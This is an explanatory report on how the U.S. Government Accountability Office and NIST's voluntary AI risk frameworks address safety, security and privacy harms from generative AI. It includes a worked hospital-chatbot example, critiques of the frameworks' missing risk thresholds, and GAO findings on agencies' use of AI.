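# Audit Offices and Voluntary Risk Frameworks in the Governance of Generative AI Harms

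## Who audits, who writes the frameworks, and what each may do

Generative AI, which includes chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, produces text, images, audio, video or code in response to a user's request. In the United States, Congress has given no agency general authority over the companies that build these systems. Much of the federal work on the harms the systems can cause falls to two bodies that cannot give those companies orders. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), an audit office that works for Congress, mostly examines what the government itself does about AI. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the Commerce Department, develops measurements, standards and technical guides. It publishes frameworks, which are organised sets of practices for managing risk that companies may follow or ignore.

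### Three kinds of harm

Generative AI differs from older AI in its production of new content, its need for vast amounts of training data and the size of its models, according to GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, an October 2024 report on how companies train and release such systems. These differences matter for harm because nobody can check in advance every answer a chatbot might give or read all the text used to train it.

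A safety harm comes from output that is dangerous or false. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), an assessment of the technology's effects on people and the environment, lists inaccurate information, undesirable content and help for malicious behaviour as safety harms. An example is a chatbot that gives a user working instructions for a weapon.

A security harm involves an attacker, who may target the model or use it against somebody else. For instance, an attacker might tamper with web pages that a developer collects as training data, so that the finished model misbehaves.

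A privacy harm exposes personal data or lets someone infer it. Training data scraped from the web contains names and addresses, and a model can memorise some of them. If a chatbot gives a private person's home address to a stranger, that is a privacy harm, even if the address was already on an obscure web page.

The kinds of harm overlap. Someone who tricks a company's chatbot into revealing customer records causes both a security harm and a privacy harm. It is harder to establish how often these harms occur. In the 2025 assessment, GAO warned that firm statements about the risks are difficult to make, partly because the technology changes quickly and partly because private developers do not disclose some key technical information. An auditor would normally demand the undisclosed records, but GAO mostly cannot.

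### What GAO can demand, and from whom

Congress created GAO in 1921. Its head, the Comptroller General, answers to Congress and not to the president. GAO presents itself as strictly nonpartisan, and its *AI Strategy* (2026), a plan for its own use of the technology, calls its reputation for objectivity the foundation of all its work. Under GAO's *Agency Protocols* (2018), its rules for dealing with the bodies it audits, a study can begin in three ways: Congress may order it, a committee or member may request it, or the Comptroller General may start it on their own authority. GAO's *The Report Process* explains that only committees, subcommittees and members of Congress may request a study.

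The statutes that define GAO's subject matter concern the government. Under section 712 of title 31 of the U.S. Code (2023), the Comptroller General investigates the receipt, disbursement and use of public money. Section 717, in the U.S. Code's *Title 31—Money and Finance*, adds the evaluation of any "program or activity the Government carries out under existing law", and it defines an agency as a federal body or the government of the District of Columbia. The Department of Veterans Affairs, for example, is working to automate medical imaging, according to a 2025 GAO report on agencies' use of generative AI. That work is a government activity and falls within GAO's remit, but a chatbot that a private company sells to the public does not.

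Agencies also have inspectors general. Each generally works inside one agency and monitors it, while GAO works for Congress from outside the agencies and can compare many of them.

Against agencies GAO's powers are strong. The governing text is section 716, the U.S. Code's *Availability of information and inspection of records*, under which each agency "shall give" the Comptroller General the information he or she requires about its duties, activities, organisation and finances. If a record does not arrive within a reasonable time, the procedure runs as follows:

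1. The Comptroller General writes to the head of the agency, stating the authority for seeing the record and the reason for wanting it.
2. The agency head has 20 days to respond, and must describe anything withheld and explain why.
3. If GAO still has not seen the record, the Comptroller General may file a report with the president, the budget director, the attorney general, the agency head and Congress.
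4. Twenty days after that report, the Comptroller General may sue in the federal district court in Washington. The court can order the agency head to produce the record and can punish disobedience as contempt.

GAO cannot, however, sue for records of activities that the president designates as foreign intelligence or counterintelligence, or for records that another statute specifically exempts. The president or the budget director can also block a suit by certifying both that the record falls within the freedom of information law's exemptions for internal deliberations or law enforcement and that releasing it could reasonably be expected to substantially impair the government's operations. Neither official may delegate that certification. GAO says its access extends to classified, business-confidential and proprietary material held by agencies, so it can usually get a document from an agency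 that received it from an AI company.

GAO has much less power over private companies. Section 716 lets the Comptroller General subpoena people outside the government, but only for records to which GAO already has access "by law or by agreement". GAO usually has no such access to the records of an AI developer with no federal money and no federal contract, so it cannot subpoena them.

A federal contract gives GAO only limited access to a contractor's records. In *Bowsher v. Merck* (1983), the U.S. Supreme Court considered three fixed-price contracts between the government and the drug company Merck, which gave GAO access to records "directly pertinent" to them. Justice Sandra Day O'Connor, writing for the Court, traced the word "directly" to a 1951 floor amendment whose author wanted to limit GAO's "snooping" in contractors' business. The Court weighed the public interest in finding waste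 and fraud against the company's interest in being left alone. It denied GAO access to records of Merck's research, marketing and other general costs, except where the company had charged those costs to the contracts. The case is about drug prices, so it is a limited guide to AI, but its reasoning suggests that selling the government a chatbot subscription does not by itself give GAO access to an AI company's training data or internal safety tests.

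For its October 2024 report, GAO's staff interviewed representatives of eight developers (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia, OpenAI and Stability AI) and read their public documents. The companies described their privacy and safety policies in general terms but gave no detailed account of their training data, which they regard as proprietary. GAO wrote that without more information about the companies' processes for curating that data, "we cannot evaluate the efficacy of those processes". GAO's investigators do not, however, need a right to records to use a public chatbot as any customer can, and they have done so with four AI platforms.

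### Three forms of advice

GAO can act on its findings in three ways, depending on whom it is addressing. These carry different weight, though people often call them all "recommendations."

A GAO recommendation is formal advice to a named agency. For *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a March report on privacy, GAO convened a panel of experts on the risks of AI, then checked whether the guidance that the White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB) issues to agencies covered those risks. It found gaps and made two recommendations to OMB, which offered no comments on the draft, according to HSToday's *GAO*, a trade-press summary. Once GAO publishes a recommendation, the agency has 60 days to tell Congress and GAO in writing what it has done or plans to do. GAO then tracks the recommendation in a public database and closes it when the agency has met its intent or events have made it irrelevant.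 GAO cannot make the agency comply, and an agency can meet the 60-day requirement by writing back to decline.

When the remedy needs legislation, GAO instead addresses Congress through a "matter for congressional consideration." It has raised more than 1,150 of these since 2000, and nearly 80 percent have closed, according to GAO's *Recommendations for Congress* (2026). That figure slightly overstates how often Congress acted, because GAO also closes matters that have gone out of date. On 9 April 2026, 277 remained open, the oldest for almost 25 years. Congress had fully dealt with 11 matters in the previous year or so. The full list there includes matters from a 2013 report on companies that resell personal information and from a 2019 report on internet privacy, which GAO subtitled *Additional Federal Authority Could Enhance Consumer Protection and Provide Flexibility*. Both reports predate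 the chatbot boom but concern the kind of data that chatbots now take in.

A policy option is the weakest of the three. In its technology assessments, GAO describes what policymakers could do and the likely advantages and drawbacks, but endorses none of the options. They are addressed to Congress, agencies, state and local governments, universities and industry, and usually include changing nothing. Nobody has to reply, and GAO has no agency to follow up with.

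Among the options in its 2025 assessment, GAO listed encouraging the use of existing frameworks, and named its own AI Accountability Framework and NIST's AI Risk Management Framework. GAO did not call on companies to adopt them. In the same table, it cautioned that testing and outside review based on such frameworks "may be insufficient, costly, and time-consuming", and that the frameworks may not keep up with the technology.

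### NIST and the three parts of enforceability

NIST was founded in 1901 as the National Bureau of Standards, and its core work is still measurement. It is a non-regulatory agency, so it does not license, inspect or fine AI companies, and a company that disregards its AI advice breaks no rule. The National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020 directed NIST to develop a voluntary risk management framework for AI. NIST published the AI Risk Management Framework (AI RMF), a general guide, in January 2023. A companion, the Generative AI Profile, followed in July 2024 and applies the framework to twelve risks of generative AI. NIST's page about the Profile, *Generative AI* (2023), describes the AI RMF as "intended for voluntary use". Many outsiders had a say in the Profile's text through a public working group and public comments, but they took on no obligation by contributing.

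The body that writes a voluntary framework cannot make it binding, but a legislature can do so by writing it into a statute, or a customer by writing it into a contract.

In this report, a rule is enforceable if it creates a legal duty, entitles someone to act on a breach, and provides for a consequence. GAO's right to agency records is enforceable because the agency must hand over the record, the Comptroller General can sue, and the court can hold an official in contempt.

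The rule is weaker without any one of these parts, and the weakness can be easy to overlook. For example, when the president certifies that a record is too sensitive, GAO's position is that the agency must still provide it, but GAO can no longer sue to get it. Agencies must also reply to a GAO recommendation within 60 days, but Congress set no penalty for failing to do so, so the pressure to reply is political. The AI RMF doesn't impose a duty at all. It can still be useful, since companies follow plenty of advice that no court would enforce, but somebody has to check whether they follow it.

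### Federal policy since 2023

Federal policy in 2023 combined voluntary commitments with some legal requirements. That year leading AI companies, including all eight that GAO later interviewed, made voluntary commitments to the White House to manage the risks of AI. On 30 October 2023 President Joe Biden signed Executive Order 14110, on the safe, secure and trustworthy development of AI. Most of the order directed the work of federal agencies. It required NIST to write a companion to the AI RMF for generative AI, which NIST released as the Profile on 26 July 2024. The order also used the Defense Production Act, a Cold War statute, to legally require developers of the most powerful models to report their safety test results to the government.

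President Donald Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, and in a new order three days later he told officials to remove barriers to American leadership in AI. The revocation removed the basis for the reporting requirement but not for the AI RMF, which rests on the 2020 Act and is older than Biden's order. The Profile was created because of the order, but it was voluntary and never had legal force. Since then the administration has preferred voluntary arrangements with the companies, most recently the White House accord that six of them signed on 29 September 2026.

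## What the NIST frameworks ask organisations to do

NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023) sets out most of its practical content in four tables, one for each of its functions: Govern, Map, Measure and Manage. Each function divides into categories, and each category into subcategories. Each subcategory states something an organisation should have in place. Map 1.5, for example, reads: "Organizational risk tolerances are determined and documented." A risk tolerance is the amount of risk an organisation is ready to bear to achieve its objectives.

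### The four functions

The Govern function applies to the organisation as a whole more than to any one AI system. Its subcategories cover legal requirements, staff training, an inventory of AI systems, the responsibility of senior executives, and plans for when a supplier's product fails.

Map concerns one system in its setting. The organisation writes down what the system is for, who will use it, which laws apply, the limits of the system's knowledge, and how likely and how serious each possible effect is. It should then know enough to make a first decision about whether to go ahead.

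Under the Measure function, staff choose metrics, starting with those for the most significant risks, and test the system before deployment and regularly while it runs. People who did not build the system should take part. If the organisation cannot measure a risk, it should record that fact. NIST warns that being unable to measure a risk does not show whether it is high or low.

Under Manage, the organisation uses what it has learned to decide whether to proceed, rank the risks, and choose whether to mitigate, transfer, avoid or accept each serious one. It also prepares to switch the system off if necessary and to tell affected people about incidents.

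The table counts the parts of each function, along with the suggested actions that NIST added for generative AI in 2024.

| Function | Categories | Subcategories | Suggested actions for generative AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Govern | 6 | 19 | 58 |
| Map | 5 | 18 | 39 |
| Measure | 4 | 22 | 72 |
| Manage | 4 | 13 | 43 |
| Total | 19 | 72 | 212 |

About half of the 72 subcategories call for documentation of some kind, including 15 of the 18 in Map. An auditor can easily ask to see a document, but it is less reassuring for the public because an organisation can describe a risk thoroughly without acting on it. A few subcategories call for more than documentation. Under Measure 2.6, the organisation should demonstrate that the system is safe and that the remaining risk does not exceed its tolerance.

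NIST sets no minimum that an organisation must meet before it can say it follows the AI RMF. It writes that the actions are not a checklist, and it lets organisations select only some categories and subcategories. A company that says it uses the AI RMF may therefore have worked through all 72 subcategories or only a handful. Nobody certifies that an organisation follows the framework. Dhiman (2026), in *Bridging AI Risk Frameworks*, contrasts the AI RMF on this point with ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI, for which accredited bodies issue certificates.

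### The seven characteristics of trustworthy AI

The second category of Measure has organisations evaluate their systems for trustworthiness. NIST breaks this down into seven characteristics:

- **Valid and reliable:** the system meets the requirements of its intended use, and keeps doing so over time.
- **Safe:** it does not endanger life, health, property or the environment.
- **Secure and resilient:** it keeps out unauthorised users, and it withstands or recovers from attacks and other unexpected events.
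- **Accountable and transparent:** people who deal with the system can get information about it and its outputs.
- **Explainable and interpretable:** people can find out how the system reached an output and what the output means.
- **Privacy-enhanced:** its design protects people from intrusion and gives them some control over facts about themselves.
- **Fair, with harmful bias managed:** its developers and operators have dealt with discrimination and other harmful bias, which may come from the data, the institution or the people using the system.

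Validity and reliability are the base for the rest. A medical chatbot that guards its records perfectly and gives wrong doses is not trustworthy.

The characteristics can also conflict. When data are sparse, for example, techniques that protect privacy can make a system less accurate. NIST says that analysis can reveal such trade-offs but cannot resolve them, because that depends on the values at stake. It also leaves the choice of metrics and their "precise threshold values" to human judgement. Its definition of safety, borrowed from an international technical specification, applies only "under defined conditions", and because the text is written for every sector, users have to define those conditions themselves.

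### The Generative AI Profile

A profile, in NIST's vocabulary, applies the AI RMF to a particular setting or technology. The one for generative AI shares its main title with the parent document: NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2024) is the Generative AI Profile, and the 2023 text is the AI RMF itself. The Profile opens with twelve risks that generative AI either creates or makes worse:

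- easier access to information about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons;
- confabulation, NIST's term for the confident falsehoods usually known as hallucinations;
- dangerous, violent or hateful content, including encouragement of self-harm;
- leaks, misuse or unmasking of personal data;
- environmental damage from the computing that models need;
- harmful bias, and outputs that become too uniform;
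- unhealthy relations between people and AI systems, such as over-reliance or emotional entanglement;
- damage to the integrity of information, including large-scale disinformation;
- weaker information security, both because AI helps hackers and because AI systems are themselves targets;
- infringement of intellectual property;
- obscene or abusive content, including sexual images of children and intimate images of adults who did not consent;
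- components from other companies, such as datasets and models, that a buyer cannot trace or vet.

NIST limited the list to risks for which evidence existed in mid-2024 and left out speculative risks from more advanced systems. On biological weapons, it cited research in which language models gave little more help than a search engine. Models have become far more capable since then, so an organisation should not rely on that finding.

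The rest of the Profile is mostly tables of suggested actions. Each action has an identifier that ties it to one subcategory of the AI RMF. For instance, MS-2.6-007 is the seventh action under Measure 2.6, the subcategory on safety. NIST lists the risks that each action addresses and the kinds of work, such as development or procurement, that each group of actions concerns. Some actions make sense only for the company that builds a model and others only for its customers, and organisations work out for themselves which apply.

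MS-2.6-007 is also typical of the Profile's guidance on safety: "Regularly evaluate GAI system vulnerabilities to possible circumvention of safety measures." (GAI is NIST's abbreviation for generative AI.) For a chatbot, this means checking whether users can get it to answer requests it is meant to refuse. On security, MS-2.7-009 reads: "Regularly assess and verify that security measures remain effective and have not been compromised." On privacy, MP-4.1-001 begins "Conduct periodic monitoring of AI-generated content for privacy risks" and also includes addressing any exposure of personal or sensitive data.

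These instructions are sensible, but they do not specify how often "regularly" is, how many tests are enough or what failure rate is too high. The Profile is much more specific about what to look for. One security action, MS-2.7-007, lists attacks that testers should try, including prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions in the material a model reads, and membership inference, in which an attacker works out whether a given person's data were in the training set. Another action, GV-4.3-002, suggests fields for an incident report, including the date and the reporter's name. A team that has never tested a chatbot would learn a good deal from these actions, but not when to stop a launch.

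The Profile's 212 actions fall under 49 of the 72 subcategories. The 23 with no actions include Map 1.5, on setting risk tolerances, and Manage 1.1, on deciding whether to proceed, where a reader would most expect help with that question. These gaps arose because the public working group behind the Profile limited itself to governance, testing before deployment, incident disclosure and the provenance of content (where a text or image came from and who has altered it), not because NIST chose to leave those subcategories out. NIST says it may add them later, and in the meantime the guidance in the AI RMF still applies to generative AI. One of the Profile's actions under Govern also comes close to filling the gap, as the following example shows.

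### An invented example: a hospital chatbot

In this invented example, a hospital plans to launch a chatbot that answers patients' questions about appointments and test results. An outside company supplies the underlying model, which the hospital has connected to its own records. Before the launch, staff run 10,000 test conversations. In 12 of them (0.12%), the chatbot reveals information about a patient other than the one asking.

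The work under **Govern** starts before the tests. Under Govern 2.3, the hospital's executives take responsibility for decisions about the chatbot's risks. Under Govern 1.1, its lawyers list the laws that apply, above all the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA), which protects medical records in the United States. Under action GV-1.3-002, the hospital sets its own minimum thresholds for performance and uses them when it approves or refuses deployment. It also draws up a plan to halt the system if the risk becomes unacceptable (GV-1.3-007) and asks its supplier for a contract clause that lets it evaluate the supplier's processes (GV-6.1-006).

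Under the **Map** function, the hospital describes the chatbot's purpose and its users, some of whom will be ill, frightened or typing on behalf of a relative. It records its risk tolerance under Map 1.5, though it can leave this blank for now. Under Map 5.1 it estimates the likelihood and magnitude of each harm. Magnitude matters because a leaked HIV result could do lasting damage, while the leaked time of an eye test would tell a stranger very little. A careful hospital would set separate tolerances for the two, though the AI RMF does not require this.

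**Measure.** Measure 2.10 covers privacy risk. Its most relevant action, MS-2.10-001, calls for red-teaming, a structured exercise in which testers try to make a system fail, to see whether the system reveals personal or confidential information. The hospital could easily miss this action because NIST tags 29 of the Profile's actions with the data privacy risk, but none of the three under Measure 2.10. Anyone who filtered the tables by "Data Privacy" would not see the test that found the 12 leaks.

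The hospital should also consider how reliable the 0.12% figure is. NIST recommends reporting measures of uncertainty along with test results. With 12 leaks in 10,000 conversations, the 95% confidence interval for the true rate runs from about 0.06% to 0.21%. This interval accounts only for chance, not for differences between testers and real users. Ordinary patients will probably trigger fewer leaks than testers who tried hard to extract records, while a determined snoop will trigger more than polite staff members who asked about appointments. Measure 2.3 calls for testing in conditions similar to those of real use, and NIST cautions that laboratory results may not match results in practice.

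**Manage.** Under Manage 1.1, the hospital decides whether to proceed with the launch. It could mitigate the risk by blocking the chatbot's access to records until the patient logs in, then rerun the tests. It could avoid the risk by cancelling the launch, or transfer part of it through insurance. It could also accept the risk, in which case Manage 1.4 has it document what remains. If it launches, it needs criteria for switching the chatbot off (MG-2.4-004). HIPAA also requires it to report breaches, and the Profile includes a reminder to do so (MG-4.3-003).

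### Two hospitals with the same result

Suppose two hospitals have done all of this with the same chatbot and obtained the same result. Under Map 1.5, the first wrote down a tolerance of 0.5% and the second 0.01%.

| | First hospital | Second hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Tolerance | 0.5% | 0.01% |
| Leaks allowed in 10,000 test conversations | 50 | 1 |
| Leaks found | 12 | 12 |
| Decision | Launch | Do not launch |
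| Leaks a month at the tolerated rate, with 1,000 conversations a day | 150 | 3 |

Each hospital set a tolerance, documented it, tested the system, compared the result with its tolerance and acted on the comparison. Both can truthfully say they follow the framework, although one is about to launch a chatbot that will leak patient data about 36 times a month if the test rate holds. Chance does not explain their different decisions, because both tolerances lie well outside the confidence interval.

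The stricter hospital also has to do more testing. To show with 95% confidence that a repaired chatbot leaks in fewer than 0.01% of conversations, it would need about 30,000 test conversations without a leak. The framework does not require a particular sample size, so a hospital could also run 500 conversations, find no leaks and accept the result.

The first hospital's freedom has limits. NIST tells organisations to follow existing rules on risk in their sector, and to set their own "reasonable" tolerance only where no established guidelines exist. HIPAA applies whatever tolerance a hospital sets, and a hospital that exposed a real patient's records could hardly defend itself by citing its own 0.5%. NIST also writes that development and deployment "should cease in a safe manner" when a system presents unacceptable risk, such as when significant harm is imminent, severe harm is already occurring,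 or there is a risk of catastrophe. This is the closest the AI RMF comes to a minimum standard, but the hospital still judges whether a dozen leaks in testing amount to imminent and significant harm.

### Does the framework ever decide whether a system may be used?

Saparning (2026), in *AI Deployment Authorisation*, argues that the AI RMF contains no thresholds or decision rules, so an organisation can comply with it fully and still not know whether its system is safe enough for a hospital. He points out that aviation regulators do more than ask airlines to map their risks. They also issue airworthiness certificates, without which an aircraft may not fly.

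Neither the AI RMF nor the Profile grants or refuses permission to use a system, but both ask organisations to do more than describe their risks. Manage 1.1 calls for a decision on whether to proceed, Measure 2.6 ties safety to a risk tolerance, and GV-1.3-002 explicitly calls for thresholds. A hospital that skipped that decision would not be following those parts of the framework. The weakness is that the organisation that wants to use the system chooses the standard, applies it and judges the result.

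Saparning's alternative is a score for each deployment on five dimensions: risk, alignment with human goals, effects on third parties, human control and auditability. Each runs from 0 to 100. A regulator would approve the deployment only if the lowest of the five scores reached a threshold:

min(R, A, E, C, T) ≥ τ

Here R, A, E, C and T are the five scores in that order, and τ is the threshold for a given country and sector. Because the rule takes the lowest score, excellent control cannot make up for poor auditability. But Saparning defines R as the expected probability and severity of harm, so under the rule as written, a more dangerous system would score higher and pass more easily. He would need to reverse that scale and the one for harm to third parties. The larger problem is that the formula does not produce τ, so a regulator has to choose it, just as the hospital had to choose between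 0.5% and 0.01%. Giving a regulator that choice is an improvement if one thinks a regulator should make it, but it does not establish the right threshold.

*CORTEX* (Muhammad, Yow and colleagues, 2025) makes the related complaint that the AI RMF gives no method for scoring risks, so an organisation cannot compare, say, a chatbot's false answers with the declining accuracy of a recommendation system. The paper wrongly lists five functions for the framework in one passage, including "Monitor" and "Document", but it is right about scoring. NIST defines risk as a combination of probability and magnitude without providing a way to calculate it. The framework therefore will not help the hospital weigh 12 leaks against, for example, 30 wrong answers about medication.

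The best defence of NIST's decision not to set a numeric risk tolerance is that its framework has to serve every kind of organisation. NIST's own summary of *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (Tabassi, 2023) describes it as "use-case agnostic" and flexible enough for organisations of all sizes and in all sectors. An error rate of 0.12% would be alarming if each error exposed a medical record but excellent if each error was a poor film recommendation, so any single limit would be wrong for nearly all of the framework's readers. Tolerances also change with technology and social norms, so a fixed limit could become outdated before NIST's first formal review of the framework, which was planned for as late as 2028.

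This reply seems to explain why the general text has no number, but not why the hospital should have to do without one. NIST partly concedes this when it writes that, where nobody has worked out how to specify a tolerance, a risk management framework may not yet be "readily applicable". It also provides for profiles, where such numbers would fit, and mentions hiring and fair housing as possible subjects. A hospital association could write a profile for patient-facing chatbots that sets a maximum leak rate. The Generative AI Profile could not easily do the same, because it too covers every sector.

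A narrower text can be firmer. *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (Barrett, Newman and colleagues, 2025) builds on the AI RMF for developers of the largest models and sets out a short list of steps as the minimum for anyone who uses it. One step is to set risk-tolerance thresholds that prevent unacceptable risks (Map 1.5). Another is to check the high-priority steps when deciding whether to go ahead with a major stage of development or deployment (Manage 1.1). NIST's own Profile has no actions under either subcategory. Developers still choose the thresholds, so two of them could disagree as widely as the two hospitals, but both would have to set thresholds to follow this profile.

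Making a framework legally binding would not automatically set a numerical limit on risk either. The European Union's AI Act is binding, yet as Dhiman explains, it sorts systems into tiers mainly by whether their intended purpose appears on a list, rather than by a measured probability of harm. Under the AI RMF, by contrast, an organisation assesses risk in context and keeps reassessing it. To stop the first hospital's launch, a legislature would have to make the rule binding and also decide how many leaks are too many, or appoint someone to decide.

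The texts cannot show whether organisations that follow them cause less harm. In 2023 NIST listed evaluating the AI RMF's effectiveness as future work. It also warned that using the framework would not by itself create the accountability and incentives that risk management needs.

### Revisions and companion documents

NIST is now revising the AI RMF, partly on political instructions. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of 23 July 2025, archived in AGORA as *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), directs NIST to "eliminate references to misinformation, Diversity, Equity, and Inclusion, and climate change". In August 2026, NIST repeated that instruction on its page for the framework and said a revised version was in progress.

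The Action Plan's instruction fits the framework's four tables only loosely. Its clearest target is Govern 3, a category on workforce diversity, equity, inclusion and accessibility. The tables do not contain the terms "misinformation" or "climate change". The closest match to climate change is Measure 2.12, which covers the environmental impact of training and running models. Misinformation features much more in the Generative AI Profile, as part of the risk to information integrity, but the Action Plan does not name the Profile.

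If NIST makes the cuts by rewording Govern 3, little of practical importance need change. If it deletes the whole category, it will also remove Govern 3.2, which covers human oversight of AI systems. The Profile lists five actions under Govern 3.2, including one on independent evaluations. Neither change would affect the two hospitals, because the Action Plan does not ask NIST to add thresholds.

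Work on security has moved faster. On 9 November 2026, NIST (2026) released a draft taxonomy of attacks on AI systems and ways to mitigate them, with comments open until 18 December. It uses the administration's new official name for AI, "Super Intelligence". The draft concentrates on agentic systems, which carry out tasks by taking actions such as opening files or sending messages, and which the 2024 Profile covers only briefly. This matters to the invented hospital because an attacker could do more with a chatbot that can look up records and email patients than with one that only talks. NIST intends the taxonomy as a common language for later standards and practice guides, so for now it will help the hospital name an attack more than decide how much protection is enough.

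On privacy, the AI RMF refers readers to a separate NIST Privacy Framework. NIST (2026) finalised version 1.1 on 8 December 2026, with changes meant to help organisations use it alongside NIST's Cybersecurity Framework. The Privacy Framework's five functions are Govern, Identify, Control, Communicate and Protect. Only Govern shares its name with a function of the AI RMF, so a hospital that uses both will have to work out how its privacy team's categories correspond to its AI team's.

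## What GAO found through document reviews and expert panels

Both hypothetical hospitals evaluated their own work, whereas an audit is done by someone with no stake in the launch. Between October 2024 and November 2026, GAO published at least five reports that bear on generative AI. For these reports, its staff reviewed documents, interviewed officials and companies, or questioned expert panels.

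### How such an audit works

An auditor first chooses criteria, the rules or good practices that an agency ought to meet, and then compares the agency's practice with them. When GAO checked agencies' inventories of their AI projects, for example, its criteria were the federal instructions on what each entry must contain. GAO looked for duplicate entries, errors and missing data, and found duplicates and empty fields.

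The auditor next looks for the cause of the gap. A field might be empty because the instructions were unclear, because the project manager never saw them, or because the department chose not to fill it in, and each cause needs a different remedy. Finally, the auditor recommends a remedy to the official who can provide it. In December 2023, GAO recommended that 15 agencies correct their inventories. Nine of those agencies were also in its July 2025 study of generative AI, and all nine recommendations were still open at that time.

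An agency can hardly argue that audit criteria imposed by Congress or the president do not apply to it. But when the criteria come from the auditor's own framework or from a panel of experts, the agency can reply that nobody told it to meet them.

### GAO's own criteria for AI

GAO published its AI Accountability Framework in June 2021, a year and a half before NIST published the AI RMF. To write it, GAO held a forum of experts from government, industry and nonprofit organisations, reviewed the literature, and asked officials and specialists to validate the results. The framework has 31 key practices under four principles:

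- Governance (nine practices) covers clear goals, defined responsibilities, a risk management plan specific to AI, compliance with the law, and outsiders' access to information about the system.
- Data (eight) covers the origin and reliability of the data used to build the model, possible bias in the data it runs on, and security and privacy.
- Performance (nine) covers metrics, tests of each component and of the whole system, and human supervision.
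- Monitoring (five) covers plans for watching the system in use, the amount of change in its data and behaviour that is acceptable, and the conditions for expanding it.

Much of this resembles the AI RMF. The main difference is that GAO also wrote for auditors, so each practice comes with questions to ask, procedures to follow and types of evidence to collect. One privacy procedure has the auditor review the agency's security and privacy assessments, see whether the tests identified deficiencies, and check how promptly staff corrected them. At the invented hospital, an auditor would request the test records, find the 12 leaks and ask how staff had responded.

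The auditor would still struggle to say whether 12 leaks were too many. GAO asks for metrics that are "precise, consistent, and reproducible", but leaves the agency to choose the acceptable values. An auditor could more easily fault a hospital for failing to set a tolerance than for setting one of 0.5%.

The experts at GAO's forum also thought outside assessors should receive test results, logs of changes and a copy of the model or its code. GAO obtained far less than that from the eight commercial developers in 2024. GAO names two of the 12 agencies in the July 2025 study, the Department of Energy and the Office of Personnel Management, as users of its framework.

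### The OMB memoranda that bind agencies

Agencies can choose whether to follow GAO's framework and the AI RMF, but they must follow OMB's memoranda on AI, which set duties and deadlines. Friedler (2025), in *The OMB Artificial Intelligence Memoranda*, calls them "intermediate instruments", meaning tools that turn high-level principles into procedures officials can carry out. Three of the memoranda matter most for generative AI.

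M-25-21, dated 3 April 2025, governs how agencies use AI. GAO explains that it requires them to update and publish their inventories at least once a year and to write a policy on acceptable uses of generative AI. The strictest requirements apply to "high-impact" AI, whose output is a principal basis for decisions with a legal or other significant effect on matters such as people's privacy, safety or access to jobs and public services. An agency must complete an impact assessment before deploying such a system and must apply OMB's minimum practices for managing risk. Its chief AI officer can waive a requirement after a written risk assessment but must report the waiver to OMB within 30 days, and the agency must publish a summary.

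M-25-22, issued the same day, governs purchases. If a system will handle personal information, the agency needs contract terms that ensure compliance with privacy law and policy, and its senior privacy official should take part from the planning stage.

OMB's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025), issued as memorandum M-26-04 on 11 December 2025, covers the purchase of large language models, the kind of model behind chatbots. It gave agencies until 11 March 2026 to update their procurement policies. Their contracts for these models must now require compliance with two principles, truth-seeking and ideological neutrality, and their staff must have a way to report outputs that violate them. The Department of Energy (2026) issued a letter in May to carry out the memorandum, which lapses after two years unless OMB's director decides otherwise.

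AI companies encounter all three only as contract terms when they want to sell to the government, not as direct orders. Even M-26-04, whose requirements bear most directly on the product itself, deals more with accuracy and political slant than with security or privacy.

Agencies have real duties, but enforcement stays mostly inside the executive branch. OMB can press an agency that falls short, but members of the public generally cannot sue over a breach. A new administration can also replace the text, as happened in April 2025, when OMB rescinded two memoranda from the Biden administration. Less changed than the politics would suggest. According to Brookings' *New OMB memos signal continuity in federal AI policy*, OMB kept the chief AI officers, their council, the agencies' governance boards and the inventories. The inventories have a firmer basis than the rest because Congress required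 them in the Advancing American AI Act of 2022.

The emphasis shifted towards speed. When the White House (2025) announced the April memoranda, it quoted the federal chief information officer, Greg Barbaccia, who blamed "unnecessary bureaucracy and outdated procurement processes" for agencies' slow adoption of AI.

Much also depends on which systems count as high-impact. In August 2026 the Office of Personnel Management told agencies that AI used to support the evaluation of job applicants probably does not, as reported in FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal hiring* (2026). OMB's definition includes decisions about access to employment, but only when the AI's output is a principal basis for them. Suppose a recruiter receives 200 applications ranked by a model and reads only the top ten. The recruiter makes the decision, but the model's ranking has already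 excluded the other 190 applicants. An agency that wants to avoid the extra work required for high-impact systems has a reason to describe such a tool as support.

### Agencies' use of generative AI

For its July 2025 report, GAO studied 12 agencies that had publicly reported uses of generative AI. It counted uses in the inventories of 11 of them, leaving out the Department of Defense, which is exempt from the reporting requirement. Generative AI uses rose almost ninefold, from 32 in 2023 to 282 in 2024, while AI uses of all kinds rose from 571 to 1,110. Generative AI's share of the total rose from about 6% to 25%.

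The count of 282 uses overstates how much generative AI was in operation. Of these, 84 were at the first stage, at which an agency has written down a need and a purpose, and another 75 were in acquisition or development. More than half had therefore not reached testing, and agencies had already retired some of the remaining 123. Internal support work, such as drafting, searching and summarising, accounted for 61% of the uses. A leak or an invented fact can cause harm in this work, but usually less directly than in the 9% of uses that concerned health and medicine.

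The inventories were also unreliable in places. The Department of Veterans Affairs did not check GAO's count of its generative AI uses in time, so GAO relied on its own reading of the inventory. NASA reported generative AI uses in 2023 but none in 2024. NASA officials attributed the drop in its total AI uses to a clearer definition of research and development in the reporting instructions, which may also explain why it reported no generative AI uses. GAO judged the data good enough for a general overview, and a ninefold rise is too large for duplicate entries to explain. It is harder to tell how much of the rise came from better reporting by agencies.

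GAO also asked officials at all 12 agencies what stood in their way. The table shows how many agencies reported each obstacle.

| Obstacle | Agencies (of 12) |
|---|---|
| Existing federal policy does not account for generative AI or could impede it | 10 |
| Too little computing power or other technical resources | 8 |
| Too little money | 7 |
| Difficulty hiring and training staff | 6 |
| Difficulty keeping policies on appropriate use up to date | 6 |
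| Biased or false outputs | 5 |
| Data security rules that may prevent some research | 5 |
| Technology that changes too fast for flexible policies | 4 |
| Delays in buying commercial tools while they await security authorisation | 3 |
| Users who cannot tell how a system reached its output | 2 |

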